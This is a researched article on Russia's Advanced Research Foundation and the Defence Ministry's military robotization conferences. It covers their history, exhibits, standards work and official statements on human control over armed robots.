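# Russia's Advanced Research Foundation and the Defence Ministry's conference on military robots

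## The conference, its organisers and the Advanced Research Foundation

"Robotization of the Armed Forces of the Russian Federation" is a military-scientific conference of the Russian Defence Ministry. The ministry first held it on 10 February 2016 at Patriot Park in the Moscow Region, where officers, officials, scientists and arms manufacturers discussed how far machines could take over dangerous work from soldiers. In *Red Robots Rising*, the American analyst Samuel Bendett (2017) described it as an annual event meant to establish what the forces would need on the battlefield over the next ten to twenty years and to justify the development of robots accordingly. He quoted its official goal as finding "unified interdepartmental approaches" to creating them.

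The word "interdepartmental" was significant because the ministry was not the only Russian state body interested in military robots. The Advanced Research Foundation (FPI, from the Russian *Fond perspektivnykh issledovaniy*) funds defence research that may well fail but would produce something new if it succeeded, and robotics has been among its fields from the start. Journalists nicknamed it "the Russian DARPA", after the US Department of Defense's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its name has also been translated as the Foundation for Advanced Studies, the Foundation for Advanced Research and the Future Research Fund. Because FPI funds experimental robots, it had an obvious reason to take part in a conference about which robots the army needs. The extent of its involvement is harder to establish, partly because of where FPI stands in relation to the ministry.

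### A foundation for risky research

FPI is the older of the institutions discussed here. A legal briefing on JD Supra (2013) traced the idea to 2010, when Dmitry Medvedev, then president, noted that Russia had no effective state apparatus comparable to DARPA for supporting defence research. According to RIA Novosti's *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012), the lower house of parliament approved the law creating the foundation on 28 September 2012 and the upper house approved it on 10 October. President Vladimir Putin signed it on 16 October. The spbtech.ru directory entry *Foundation for Advanced Research (FPI)* lists it as Federal Law No. 174-FZ. The foundation entered the state register on 21 December.

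Siberian Federal University's *Принят закон о Фонде перспективных исследований* (2012), a short notice of the law's passage, gives the law's wording on FPI's purpose. FPI is to promote research and development for defence and state security that carries a high degree of risk, meaning that nobody can be sure of getting the "qualitatively new results" it aims at. Its functions begin with forming a scientific picture of the most important threats to the country's defence, their causes and how to remove them. It then chooses the main lines of high-risk research, looks for promising ideas and designs, and commissions and tests them. Finally, it must develop those ideas until theory or experiment shows that using them is possible and worthwhile. These functions don't include equipping the troops, so even if FPI shows that a robot works, someone else has to decide to buy it.

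*О Фонде перспективных исследований*, a set of slides from the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI) with figures up to 2023, describes how the foundation works in practice. FPI funds small preliminary projects, laboratories under its own direction and full projects. Funding ceilings range from 3 million roubles for work lasting up to a year to 2 billion roubles for work lasting two or three years. Work starts at level 2 of the technology-readiness scale, which measures how close an idea is to a finished product, and goes no further than level 6. By then a project should have a team, a technology and a demonstrator. FPI transfers results free of charge for defence and state needs, and can sell or license them for other uses.

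The slides report 878 pieces of intellectual property between 2013 and 2023. Federal bodies and state corporations received 253 of them, and other organisations took licences on 514. These are the foundation's own figures, and they measure transfers of rights rather than equipment in use. FPI also defines success loosely. It treats a result as implemented if officials use it in drafting strategic planning documents, or if a federal body uses it in large-scale experiments. By that standard, a robot that no unit ever receives could still count as a success if it influenced a plan. This may be one reason FPI takes part in discussions of doctrine.

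A board of fifteen trustees governs the foundation. Seven represent the government, seven represent the president, and the fifteenth is the general director. TASS, the state news agency, reported in January 2013 that Putin had named the first fourteen, with Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, as chairman. Days later Putin appointed the general director, Andrei Grigoriev, a retired lieutenant general who also sat on the government's Military-Industrial Commission. Medetsky (2013), in *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed*, quoted Rogozin as saying the job called for a "fireball" with a sense for the newest things.

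FPI had 150 million roubles for its first year, when it still had to find an office and hire people. Rogozin expected at least 3 billion roubles a year (about $100 million at the time) once research picked up. TASS put the planned staff at up to 100. Alexander Golts, a Moscow journalist who covered defence, told Medetsky that he had heard nothing noteworthy about Grigoriev. His larger objection was that Russia lacked the community of experts who could recognise a promising idea, and that most of its factories had equipment too old to turn such an idea into a product.

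TASS listed robotics among FPI's intended fields, along with new materials, microelectronics and hypersonics. In *Фонд перспективных исследований в системе оборонных инноваций*, a report for the Military-Industrial Commission's public council, Klabukov, Kramnik and Lebedev (2013) advised on what FPI might do, but they were not setting out FPI's own programme. They sorted Russia's military technologies into three groups by competence. Combat aircraft, submarines and air defence went into the top group. Ground robots, underwater drones and light and medium aerial drones went into the second, where Russia's competence was insufficient or partly lost, and heavy and armed drones went into the third. The three argued that Russia needed as much automation as possible because it was thinly populated and had a long, troubled southern border, and they suggested projects including a deep-sea robot,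 a powered exoskeleton and a cargo-carrying multicopter. They also treated the tactics for using new technologies as a separate research task, which is close to what the ministry's conference later took up. Grigoriev was among the people they thanked for their help.

### The ministry's centre and the programme to 2025

Sixteen months after Putin signed the FPI law, a government resolution of 15 February 2014 provided for the Defence Ministry's own robotics body, the Main Robotics Research and Test Center. The ministry made it the lead researcher on military robots. *Russia to develop further robotics amid foreign advanced military robots*, a 2016 TASS text republished by the trade site Army Recognition, gives the fullest description of the centre. It reads very much like the centre's account of itself and praises its "top-notch scientific capabilities", so it is a good guide to the centre's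 intended role but weak evidence of its performance.

The problem was a lack of coordination, although accounts differ on where it lay. According to the text in Army Recognition, different departments had dealt with robotics without a clear plan. Bendett emphasised industry, where many companies and organisations were designing platforms independently. The two accounts are compatible, because when no single customer specifies what it wants, every firm builds what it thinks will sell. The exhibits at the first conference still included robots that contractors had developed on their own initiative and at their own expense.

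Sergey Shoigu, then defence minister, headed the ministry's commission on the development of robotics. In October 2014 he approved a programme running to 2025, which the ministry's robotics centre had drawn up. Bendett calls it "Creation of Prospective Military Robotics through 2025", and Army Recognition calls it "Robotization 2025". The centre also wrote a concept for using robots in the field and began work on state military standards that would set common requirements for them. It formed a scientific and technical board to examine contractors' proposals, started a list of manufacturers and planned regular visits to them. In 2016 it still had to find a method for deciding which missions justify a robot, and another for working out how many robots of each kind the forces should have.

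The conference followed from this work, since the centre needed to hear from the people who would build the machines and the people who would use them before setting common requirements. Bendett considered the new order the most important development in Russian unmanned systems, but he warned that several government bodies with overlapping duties might become "their own worst enemy". FPI seems to have been less closely tied to this reform than his essay implies by listing it alongside the programme, the commission and the conference. It already existed when the ministry began to reorganise its robotics work, and the law had given it a mandate far wider than robots.

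### What the ministry means by robotization

The text in Army Recognition defines robotization as a set of agreed organisational and technical measures for exploring unmanned or highly automated technologies, "making troops fully or partially redundant on combat and other dangerous missions". The definition covers changes to units, training and supply as well as the purchase of machines. A primary aim is to reduce deaths and injuries among soldiers. The ministry also wanted to gain new capabilities from existing equipment and reduce the scope for human error in battle.

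Russian planners count in units called "robotic complexes". Each consists of a base platform (a chassis suited to land, air or water), mission equipment (usually in detachable modules such as sensors, communications or electronic-warfare gear), and everything needed to prepare, control and maintain the robot.

The Uran-6 is a mine-clearing robot that Bendett describes as a Russian version of the Croatian MV-4. Army engineers practised with it at two training ranges during the Tsentr 2015 exercise, and Russian sappers later used it in Syria to clear mines and improvised explosives from recaptured areas. Under the ministry's definition, the complex includes the vehicle, the post from which a soldier controls it, the means of delivering it to the site, the fuelling or charging equipment, the spare parts, the manuals and the facility for training operators. A Uran-6 therefore keeps the sapper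 away from the blast, but the job still requires people. The definition also affects how one reads official numbers. Army Recognition reports that between 2011 and 2016 the forces' stock of aerial drones grew ninefold while ground robots tripled and naval ones quadrupled, but it gives no starting figures, so the increases may have been from a small base.

### Two robotics centres and two chains of command

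FPI and the Defence Ministry each have a robotics centre, and the names are easy to confuse. FPI's is the National Center for the Development of Technology and Basic Elements of Robotics. As its name indicates, it works on the technologies and components of robots, and it built the experimental ground vehicle Marker with the firm Android Technology. The ministry's Main Robotics Research and Test Center tests robots, drafts requirements for the armed forces, and organised the first robotization conference. A news item that mentions only "the robotics centre" at that meeting most likely means the ministry's. The National Center appears much less in early accounts. Neither the 2016 text in Army Recognition nor Bendett's 2017 essay mentions it, so other sources are needed to establish when FPI founded it and who has led it.

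The two centres also answer to different bodies. The nickname "Russian DARPA" is misleading on this point, because DARPA is part of the US Department of Defense. TASS reported in 2013 that FPI would answer to the Russian government as a whole, not solely to the Defence Ministry. Rogozin said he also wanted breakthroughs for the other security services, and named the Interior Ministry and the Federal Security Service (FSB). FPI's slides from a decade later still list the Defence Ministry as one customer, alongside the Ministry of Industry and Trade and the state corporations. FPI's people at the robotization conference therefore come from a separate body, and their presence does not by itself make FPI an organiser or commit the ministry to anything FPI shows.

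FPI is only partly separate from the Defence Ministry. Its budget was to come entirely from the state armament programme, which *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021) describes as the armed forces' procurement cycle. FPI thus draws on the same plan that pays for the ministry's weapons, and it depends on customers like the ministry to take its work beyond a demonstrator. These ties suggest that the two talk regularly, but they are not evidence about any particular meeting.

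Grigoriev appears to no longer run the foundation. The company-register data in OpenSanctions' *Advanced Research Foundation* entry list Maxim Vakshtein as general director and Grigoriev without a role. The entry does not date the change, so it is not evidence that the leadership changed in 2025 or 2026. According to the entry, FPI is active, is the sole owner of a company called Era FPI, and is under sanctions from the United States, the European Union and several other governments.

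The way Russia develops military technology has changed more clearly than the foundation has. In 2021 Bendett and colleagues still called Russia an outlier among major powers for its state-driven, top-down model of innovation, although it had begun to draw more on civilian advances. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found that new drones tend to start outside the formal defence industry. Civilian engineers and volunteers built the Molniya drone at what she calls the "garage" level, and the state provided money, standards and mass production after such designs had succeeded in combat. FPI and the ministry's programme, by contrast, had begun with officials choosing the direction of research and a commission deciding what the army needed.

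## What accounts of the meetings record, and where the foundation appears

The available accounts of the robotization conference cover two meetings, in February 2016 and March 2017, and none mentions a speaker, paper or stand from FPI. Most come from people or organisations with an interest in the event, such as the officer whose centre organised it, a company showing its drones, and the university of a professor who gave a paper. They cover dates, places and exhibits reasonably well but are patchy on who attended, which limits what anyone can conclude from FPI's absence from them.

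### Patriot Park, February 2016

The ministry announced the first meeting two months ahead. In December 2015 Colonel Roman Kordyukov, the ministry's head of research and development, told a Russian radio station that more than 150 participants had confirmed. He probably meant organisations, since the state news agency Sputnik ran his remarks under the headline *Over 150 Firms Expected at Russian Defense Robotics Conference in February*.

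The TASS text in Army Recognition, published afterwards, reports that more than 950 participants attended, over 150 "examples and technologies" were on display, and almost twice as many visitors came as the ministry had expected. Sergei Popov, the head of the ministry's robotics centre, gave the same numbers in an interview that appears in English as Military Review's *Artificial intelligence recruits young scientists*. The two texts match almost sentence for sentence, down to the number of doctorates on the centre's advisory board, so they are probably not independent sources. TASS seems to have turned the interview into an article, or both drew on one ministry text. Either way, the attendance figure comes from the organiser, which had reason to report high attendance.

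The fullest description of who ran and attended the meeting comes from an exhibitor, United Instrument Manufacturing Corporation (UIMC). UIMC was a state-owned electronics holding within Rostec, the state defence and technology conglomerate. Its press release, which Russian Aviation published on the opening day as *UIMC has presented plans for a new multicopter attack system* (2016), credits the event to the ministry's robotics centre and the ministry's directorate for research and technological support of advanced technologies. The directorate also appears at other meetings, including some where FPI was present. UIMC listed the participants by type: leaders of the armed forces, representatives of the Military-Industrial Commission, law enforcement agencies, the Academy of Sciences, industrial enterprises, and designers from its own firms and other research organisations.

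The exhibits ranged from equipment already in service to designs on paper. Besides the Uran-6 mine-clearer, Army Recognition mentions the Uran-14 firefighting robot, the Eleron and Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones, and the MARS A-800, a vehicle meant to accompany infantry. UIMC presented plans for a family of small rotary-wing aircraft: a robot helicopter for surveillance and cargo, a copter for correcting artillery fire, another for reconnaissance, and an attack multicopter that would fire standard rockets at tanks.

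UIMC's deputy chief executive, Sergey Skokov, said the company had already minimised the human role in managing these aircraft. His account of how they would fly isn't entirely clear. He said in one remark that each drone follows its own specified route, and in another that the drones choose their own routes and interact with other robots. The second is much harder, since a drone on a set route needs little more than an autopilot. Popov was more cautious in his interview, saying that a robot still needs human participation, however clever and autonomous it is.

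The exhibit closest to what the ministry later discussed was a control post for drones and ground robots, which Vega, a radio-engineering concern, had mounted on a KAMAZ-43116 truck chassis. It had workstations for five operators and what UIMC called a supercomputer. UIMC said a crew could control up to ten air and ground robots at once from the post, or two per operator. The post took 15 minutes to deploy and could work on its own for up to seven days. Leonid Khozin, UIMC's spokesman, gave RIA Novosti the same details, which Russian Aviation's *Robot Warfare* (2016) repeated, so both versions go back to the company. It is unclear from either version how much of the work the computer did, and so whether the crew had to steer each robot separately or could give all ten a common task, which would be a far greater advance.

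### Kubinka, March 2017

The second meeting took place on 23 March 2017 at the same venue, Patriot Park in Kubinka, west of Moscow. The best account of its programme is Kazan Federal University's *Professor Evgeni Magid took part in the military scientific conference* (2017), a notice about the head of its Laboratory of Intelligent Robotic Systems. The university described the aim as practical recommendations on operating robots, methods of using them and promising directions for their development in the armed forces. Alexander Mironov, who headed the ministry's research directorate, told the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that participants would try to work out "common approaches" to creating robotic systems and prepare recommendations for their use.

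Kazan Federal University listed the Defence, Interior and Emergency Situations ministries, the Security Council, Rostec and the nuclear corporation Rosatom among those present, and ended the list with "etc." It named three of the exhibitors: Android Technology, the Aurora design bureau and Dolomant.

Magid spoke in an "open section" on possible directions for the group use of military robots, in which several robots, often in the air and on the ground, carry out one task under shared control. His paper modelled how a group of drones could work with a ground robot to plan its route while the criteria for a good path changed. A ground robot can detect only what its own sensors can reach, so drones overhead can show it obstacles much earlier. The shortest path may not be the safest, and a robot that switches from one criterion to the other partway may need a new route. This is a research problem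 in planning and coordination, and nothing in the paper's title is specific to weapons. Its place in the programme shows that the ministry was asking civilian academics for help with group use, a year after Vega had shown its control truck.

*Metal Warriors*, Sputnik's report on the exhibition, draws on *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* and says there were about a hundred new robots, due to enter service soon. The machines it describes were heavier and better armed than most of those mentioned in accounts of the first meeting. They included the Uran-9, a tracked combat robot with a 30 mm cannon and guided missiles, and the Vikhr, a 14.7-tonne remote-controlled vehicle built on the chassis of an infantry fighting vehicle. The report also describes an unmanned boat for finding mines and enemy divers, and a small reconnaissance drone that a soldier could launch from a container. Defence Blog reported 89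 robots at the Patriot centre, including an unmanned boat and an updated Vikhr. That may be the same exhibition, but Defence Blog's report is undated, doesn't name the conference and gives the boat a much longer range than Sputnik does, so it can't confirm Sputnik's count.

Sputnik also described the Nerekhta, an armoured platform that takes 18 interchangeable modules and can carry ammunition, evacuate wounded soldiers or fight. An accompanying video showed a form of group use, with a helicopter scouting for a command post that was built on one Nerekhta and controlled a separate "fighter" robot.

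### Related meetings after 2017

It is unclear whether the ministry held a third meeting under the same title. Bendett still described the conference as an annual event in a June 2020 talk, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published as *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020). He gave no date or place for any later session. The series may have continued with little or no press coverage, or the ministry may have covered its subject at other events instead. Several meetings on similar themes took place and are easy to mistake for successors to the conference.

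One was an April 2018 workshop on problems in creating military and special-purpose robots. Magid's laboratory was represented again, according to Kazan Federal University's *Professor of the Laboratory of intelligent robotic systems spoke at the workshop* (2018), but the host was the scientific and technical council of the Military-Industrial Commission, not the Defence Ministry.

The ministry's large annual Army forum also hosted discussions of military robotics. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), by the American research organisation CNA, the first forum, in 2015, included a round table on the state and prospects of the field. By 2020 the programme had over 70 round tables and small conferences. CNA lists only those concerned with information technology and AI, so the robotization conference may have met that year even though it isn't on the list.

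In April 2025 the ministry held a scientific and technical conference on ground robots, where Andrey Belousov, by then defence minister, announced larger deliveries. TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025) reports him as saying that industry and volunteer organisations had supplied several hundred ground robots in 2024. The conference dealt with their use in the war in Ukraine, a narrower and more urgent subject than the one the ministry had set in 2016. TASS reported that senior ministry officials, federal agencies, manufacturers and the ministry's own research organisations attended, and did not mention FPI.

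### How much FPI's absence from the lists means

The participant lists omit FPI, but this is not strong evidence that it was absent, because the lists are incomplete. In 2016 UIMC named only types of institution, and FPI could belong under "other research organizations". FPI's director at the time, Grigoriev, could also have attended as a member of the Military-Industrial Commission. There is no evidence that he did, but the press release would not show it either way. The Kazan list for 2017 is more specific, but it comes from an account of a professor's trip, which did not need to list every agency present.

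A list of this kind can cover the foundation without naming it, as one did before the Army forum of 2020. The ministry's research directorate organised a conference there on AI for defence and security. *AI Technologies for State Defence&Security At ARMY-2020*, an advance notice in New Defence Order. Strategy, lists "funds and institutes supporting innovation" among the expected participants but names none of them. CNA later identified Maksim Vakshtein of the "Fund of Perspective Research", another translation of FPI's name, as one of the speakers. So an FPI representative spoke at a conference run by one of the two bodies behind the robotization meetings, though on a different subject and three years after the Kubinka meeting.

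Closed sessions are a further reason for caution, because FPI could have taken part in them without leaving a public trace, though their existence isn't evidence that it did. The phrase "open section" in the Kazan notice implies that other sections were closed. The Saint Petersburg robotics institute ЦНИИ РТК also separated open and closed sessions at a conference in November 2017. Its public timetable, *Регламент работы 28-й Международной научно-технической конференции «Экстремальная робототехника (ЭР-2017)»* (2017), includes a transfer for people attending a closed round table at a military communications academy. According to the CNAS transcript, Bendett expected both classified and unclassified discussions at the Army forum and described the ministry's robotics programme to 2025 as a classified document. If officers discussed that programme in detail at Patriot Park, they presumably did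 so in closed sessions, which might well have included any FPI paper on unfinished military research.

The indirect evidence from the exhibition is weak. Android Technology, FPI's partner on the Marker, exhibited in 2017, but it has its own products and customers, and the Kazan notice doesn't list what it brought. The Nerekhta has a slightly closer connection to FPI, because Bendett said in the same talk that FPI had tested one in 2014 for AI and cooperation with drones. The video that Sputnik described showed similar cooperation. But the manufacturer or the ministry could exhibit a vehicle that FPI had once used for tests, and Sputnik did not mention the foundation in connection with the Nerekhta.

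A different conference, which opened eleven days after the Kubinka meeting, provides much better evidence of FPI's place in these discussions. From 3 to 7 April 2017, more than 250 specialists from over 100 organisations met at Dombai, a resort in the North Caucasus, and heard over 150 papers on military, dual-use and special-purpose robots. The conference's resolution, Перспективные системы и задачи управления (2017) ("Advanced Systems and Control Problems"), lists FPI and its National Center separately among the bodies that took part in and supported the event, along with the ministry's research directorate. The plenary sessions covered the robotization of the armed forces and the group use of robots against an opponent, subjects that overlapped heavily with Kubinka's.

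The resolution also helps to date the National Center. It cites a presidential decree on the center, dated 16 December 2015, among its legal foundations. That was eight weeks before the first robotization conference, so the center might easily have had nothing to show in February 2016. By April 2017 it had an expert council and a council of lead developers, and the Dombai participants thought it could help coordinate the work of the ministries, industry and universities.

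The participants recommended that the National Center update the programme of priority research on robot technologies, have its expert council list the most urgent projects, and speed up a register of test ranges. It was also to look into asking the communications ministry for radio frequencies on which to control robots. Another recommendation was for the center to work with the Defence Ministry, through the research directorate and the office for advanced interservice research, to propose studies of how robots would be used in practice. The participants found that too little such research existed, and argued that without it the ministry could not specify in advance what future robots should do. The recommendations don't show that the studies were carried out, but they do show that people close to the ministry saw FPI's center as a natural partner on the question the robotization conference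 was meant to answer.

Given these contacts, someone from FPI probably attended at least one of the robotization meetings. A larger role is less likely, at least in 2016. UIMC was vague about the participants but named the two organisers precisely, and both belonged to the Defence Ministry. The Dombai organisers had FPI's support and acknowledged it by name.

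## Doctrine, standards and the foundation's own tests

In 2016 the Defence Ministry could explain why it wanted robots more easily than it could say what they should do. Its robotics centre was drafting common requirements for machines before settling their missions, a problem that also troubled the Dombai participants a year later. FPI's director was meanwhile predicting wars in which soldiers would no longer shoot at each other. Both institutions wanted people out of the line of fire, but their statements differed more on whether a person should still decide when a robot shoots.

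### What the ministry wanted from robots

In a 2016 interview in Military Review, Sergei Popov, the head of the ministry's centre, argued for using robots on missions that are dangerous, complex and laborious, and that carry great responsibility for the result. His example was clearing a minefield under fire, where he saw no reason to risk lives if a robot could do the job. He wanted robots mainly where crewed vehicles were impossible or impractical to use.

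Popov wanted to automate the operations that carry the most responsibility, in order to limit human error. This is surprising, since many people would want a human in charge where a mistake would do the most harm. Applied to weapons, his reasoning would favour letting the machine decide, although he didn't go that far. He also said that no robot can do without human participation, but he was probably thinking of the people who keep a robot running, since the remark came at the end of a list of control posts, fuelling equipment and spare parts.

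The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016) summarised an interview in which Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, made a bolder promise of combat robots that could act independently, in special units under a single control system. The summary appeared twelve days after the first robotization conference, but Popov was speaking to the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets*, not at the conference. Viktor Murakhovsky, a military expert whom *Moskovsky Komsomolets* also consulted, thought any major advance depended on artificial intelligence.

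By 2020 the ministry was more specific about what it wanted. In his CNAS talk that June, Bendett attributed the change to Russia's intervention in Syria, after which the ministry began telling firms what it needed. It wanted robots that could recognise targets independently, use weapons and work in groups and swarms. They had to function day and night, under fire, amid radiation or chemical contamination, and against electronic warfare such as jamming, which drowns out a robot's radio signals. It also wanted groups that could organise themselves quickly and a way to resupply them with ammunition in battle.

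Some of these requirements conflict with human control. A robot that depends on an operator's radio commands becomes useless once the enemy jams the link. The obvious remedy is to let it carry on alone, but then nobody can approve a shot. Jamming is only one of the threats. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) summarises a 2020 article by Russian military analysts who worried about malware planted before a mission and about false commands, including an order to self-destruct. They wanted on-board AI to protect the vehicle as a crew would.

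Bendett didn't say where the ministry had set out its list, and Thomas was drawing on military journals. There is better evidence that the robotization conference discussed autonomy in general. In *AI Development in Russia*, a 2020 podcast transcript from Mind Matters News, Bendett said that ERA, the ministry's research campus on the Black Sea, hosted the annual conference and that autonomy, including how people should control it, was "always at the top of the agenda". ERA opened in late 2018, so if he was right, the conference continued after the 2017 meeting. He named no speakers or papers and did not mention FPI as a participant.

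### What a common standard would fix

According to Defense Update, the Military-Industrial Commission's robotics group also set minimum requirements for movement, navigation and defining targets, so that robots could operate with soldiers. It probably did so in 2015, before the first conference, since the report describes field evaluation in 2016 as still to come. Such requirements can keep inadequate robots out of the army, but they don't make robots compatible with each other, as the ministry's common standards would have to.

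A unit may want to use one truck, like the control post that Vega exhibited in 2016, to control one firm's tracked mine-clearer and another firm's wheeled vehicle for carrying wounded soldiers. The firms must first agree on common messages, so that both vehicles accept the same basic commands and report their position, fuel level and faults in the same format. Otherwise each vehicle needs its own console and trained operator, which limits how many a truck with five workstations can control.

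The firms must also agree on radio frequencies, encryption, how much video each vehicle may send and what each vehicle does when the signal drops. Choices that are sensible on their own can conflict. For example, if the mine-clearer stops where it is while the casualty carrier automatically drives home, one may block the other in the only safe lane through a minefield.

The unit also needs a common way to describe the machines. In *Классификация робототехнических комплексов военного назначения* (2022), a paper on classifying military robots, Panamareva, Antropov and Khusnutdinov of ERA wrote that Russia still had no clear system of classification, standardisation and unification because active development had begun so recently. This was six years after the ministry's centre announced that it was drafting standards. The three researchers worked at the ministry's own campus, so they are unlikely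 to have missed a system in general use.

They objected that a commander can learn nothing about a vehicle from a name like "Uran". They proposed a code giving its environment and running gear, weight class, purpose and model. In their example, "РТК – СН 200 ТПРС 4 СВО 1" means a medium-weight, wheeled ground robot with four axles, built to carry wounded soldiers and fitted with the first of three weapon sets. That set would be effective against infantry, light armour and low-flying aircraft. The casualty carrier in the case above could have this code, which would distinguish it from the mine-clearer.

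The code was also meant to keep information from the enemy, so it could not match any name used in the media. The researchers chose features that a scout could report at first sight of an unfamiliar robot. This makes the code useful for a map or a radio report, but it leaves out which commands a robot accepts and what it does when it loses contact, because a scout cannot see these. Even if the ministry adopted the code, the firms would still have to settle the messages and the radio link separately.

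A standard must also give the army a way to check firms' claims. The day after the 2017 conference, Mironov, of the ministry's research directorate, said in Interfax's *Russian military to conduct comparative test of combat robots in summer* that the ministry would compare the Nerekhta, Soratnik and Uran-9 in July. None had passed state tests, and "Every company claims that its robot is the best," he said. A common test gives the buyer firmer evidence than such claims. For example, one civil Russian standard in the gostinfo.ru catalogue sets the procedure, equipment and measurements for testing how well remote-controlled robots search a maze, with repeated attempts to show how reliable each robot is.

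In Sputnik's *Robocode* (2017), published less than three weeks before the second conference, Alexei Kononov, a senior expert at FPI, called for a unified system of testing robots on ranges. He wanted at least three "robodromes", for naval, ground and aerial robots, and proposed adapting existing ranges instead of building new ones. He said testers would have to consider how robots behaved autonomously and how to keep the ranges safe. Sputnik's headline writers promised "rules of conduct" for combat robots by the end of the summer, but the remarks Sputnik quoted were about test ranges. The interview shows that FPI was working on a subject close to the conference's, but not that Kononov took part in the conference.

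Testing remained a problem, particularly for AI. At ERA, Zayara, Nazarov and Zaytseva (2023) found that acceptance tests for ground robots still concentrated on performance characteristics. They proposed that testers treat AI as a complex ability and break it down into parts. In June 2023, according to iis.ru (2023), the ministry's AI department discussed national and international AI standards with representatives of more than thirty organisations. This meeting was separate from the robotization conference and covered AI generally.

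Putting standards into practice may have been harder than writing them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how the ministry spent two decades developing standards for automated command systems, including terminology and communication protocols. Front-line units still relied on commercial and volunteer-built software. CSIS blamed slow institutes, poor data and divided responsibility, and found that some of the standards didn't address newer needs such as interoperability. Robots from rival firms would probably have had the same problems.

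### FPI's officials and the decision to fire

In October 2015, four months before the first conference, FPI's deputy general director, Igor Denisov, gave an interview to the radio station Ekho Moskvy. As Thomas quotes him, he counted as robots remote-controlled platforms, systems that make decisions automatically, and systems that decide with incomplete knowledge of their surroundings. His ideal robot would be fully autonomous and solve problems as a person does. The robots of the time worked under human control, and he conceded that it was hard to say any military system met that ideal yet.

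Denisov's definition covers both a remote-controlled mine-clearer and a machine that chooses its own targets. In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, Nadibaidze (2022) distinguishes automated systems, which follow a script for a defined task, from autonomous ones, which work without detailed rules and are therefore harder to predict. A robot that decides on incomplete information is closer to an autonomous system. Calling it a robot does not settle whether it should be allowed to use a weapon.

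FPI had earlier described a future in which the operator stayed in charge. In The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers*, a representative of the foundation said its aim was to move a person as far as possible from enemy fire and give him control of the robots fighting for him. Grigoriev similarly predicted in 2016 "a war of operators and vehicles", in which soldiers would no longer shoot each other.

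Vitaly Davydov, FPI's deputy director, went further in 2020. In a CNAS publication, Bendett quotes him as saying that robots were inevitable if "we do not want people to die on the battlefield", and that they would gradually replace people because they could act faster, more accurately and more selectively. Speed and accuracy might only describe a better remote-controlled weapon, but "selectively" suggests that the robot would also be better at choosing what to hit. Davydov didn't explicitly propose removing the operator, but his argument leaves the operator a smaller role than Grigoriev's did. Bendett doesn't say where either man was speaking, so neither statement can be attributed to the robotization conference.

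Russia's official position was that a person must approve a weapon's use of force. Bendett (2018), in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, quoted it as the "inadmissibility of loss of meaningful human control". In 2020 he told a CNAS audience that Russian delegates took the same position in United Nations debates on autonomous weapons. The AI would analyse the situation and recommend an action, and a person would press the button. Dul'nev and Korablin, two Russian military authors whom Thomas cites, wrote in 2019 that only a human using remote control was trusted to open fire.

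This policy also suited the technology Russia had. Bendett (2018), in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots*, noted that Shoigu had spoken specifically about remote-controlled vehicles, and concluded that the government was focusing on human control because battlefield autonomy was proving hard to achieve. If so, better technology could weaken the commitment to human control. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* concluded that Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems once they became feasible. The more recent CSIS study, however, still found that Russian doctrine left formal authority with commanders.

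FPI and the ministry therefore did not openly disagree. Grigoriev's war of operators fits the official line, and Davydov's prediction fits it only if a person still approves each attack. A robot whose control link is jammed is a harder case, because it must either stop fighting or fight without permission. The three FPI officials' statements don't settle which it should do.

### The 2018 AI proposal

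In March 2018 FPI proposed that the ministry standardise AI development along four lines: image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous military systems, and information support for a weapon's life cycle, meaning the data needed to develop, maintain and retire it. "Standardise" is slightly misleading, because the four lines are development priorities and would not by themselves make two firms' robots compatible. They do match what the ministry wanted, since a robot needs image recognition to identify a target and control software to act on what it has found.

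Bendett reported the proposal in April 2018 and mentioned it again in the CNAS talk and the podcast. Each time he said FPI had submitted or proposed it to the ministry but did not name a venue, so it is unknown whether FPI presented it at a public event, or where.

It may be connected with a conference on AI held the same month. According to Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, the Defence Ministry held the AI conference with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Academy of Sciences. The organisers invited Russian and foreign developers to assess the state of AI around the world, and ministry officials then released a ten-point plan. The plan included an AI laboratory at ERA, war games to study how AI would change military operations, and an annual AI conference.

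The plan called for FPI and the Academy to prepare proposals for a National Center for Artificial Intelligence. They were also to work with the education ministry and the agency for scientific organisations on a system for checking whether "intellectual technologies" met given requirements. This second task is close to the testing that Kononov had discussed a year earlier. But the ten points don't include FPI's four lines, and nothing in Bendett's account shows that FPI presented those lines at the conference.

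Accounts differ on who wrote the plan. Bendett's July 2018 article credits ministry officials with releasing it, while a 2019 article on the American Foreign Policy Council site says FPI, the Academy and the ministry assembled it. FPI may have helped draft it without hosting the conference. Either way, that conference was not the robotization conference, which Bendett discussed separately in the podcast.

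Progress along FPI's four lines has been uneven. CSIS reports that the Russian military now rates its processing of images and audio at technology-readiness levels 6 to 9, but its processing of written and spoken language at only 1 to 3. Image recognition thus became a practical priority. The wartime need to find targets in drone footage and the large amount of footage available explain much of the progress in image recognition, so FPI's proposal need not have caused it.

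### Marker, from test vehicle to Ukraine

Marker gave FPI a real vehicle on which to try these ideas. Army Technology dates the start of work to March 2018, the month of the AI proposal, so the vehicle could not have been shown at the 2016 or 2017 robotization conference. Participants at a later session at ERA might have discussed it, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The public first saw Marker in a video in early February 2019. Rovery, in *Russia's FPI unveils Marker armed UGV*, described a tracked vehicle with a Kalashnikov machine gun and two anti-tank missiles. An operator could control it remotely, or it could work beside a soldier and aim at the target he chose with his weapon's sight. Marker's open architecture would let engineers add equipment without redesigning the vehicle, which would make it a convenient testbed for the kind of common interface the ministry wanted.

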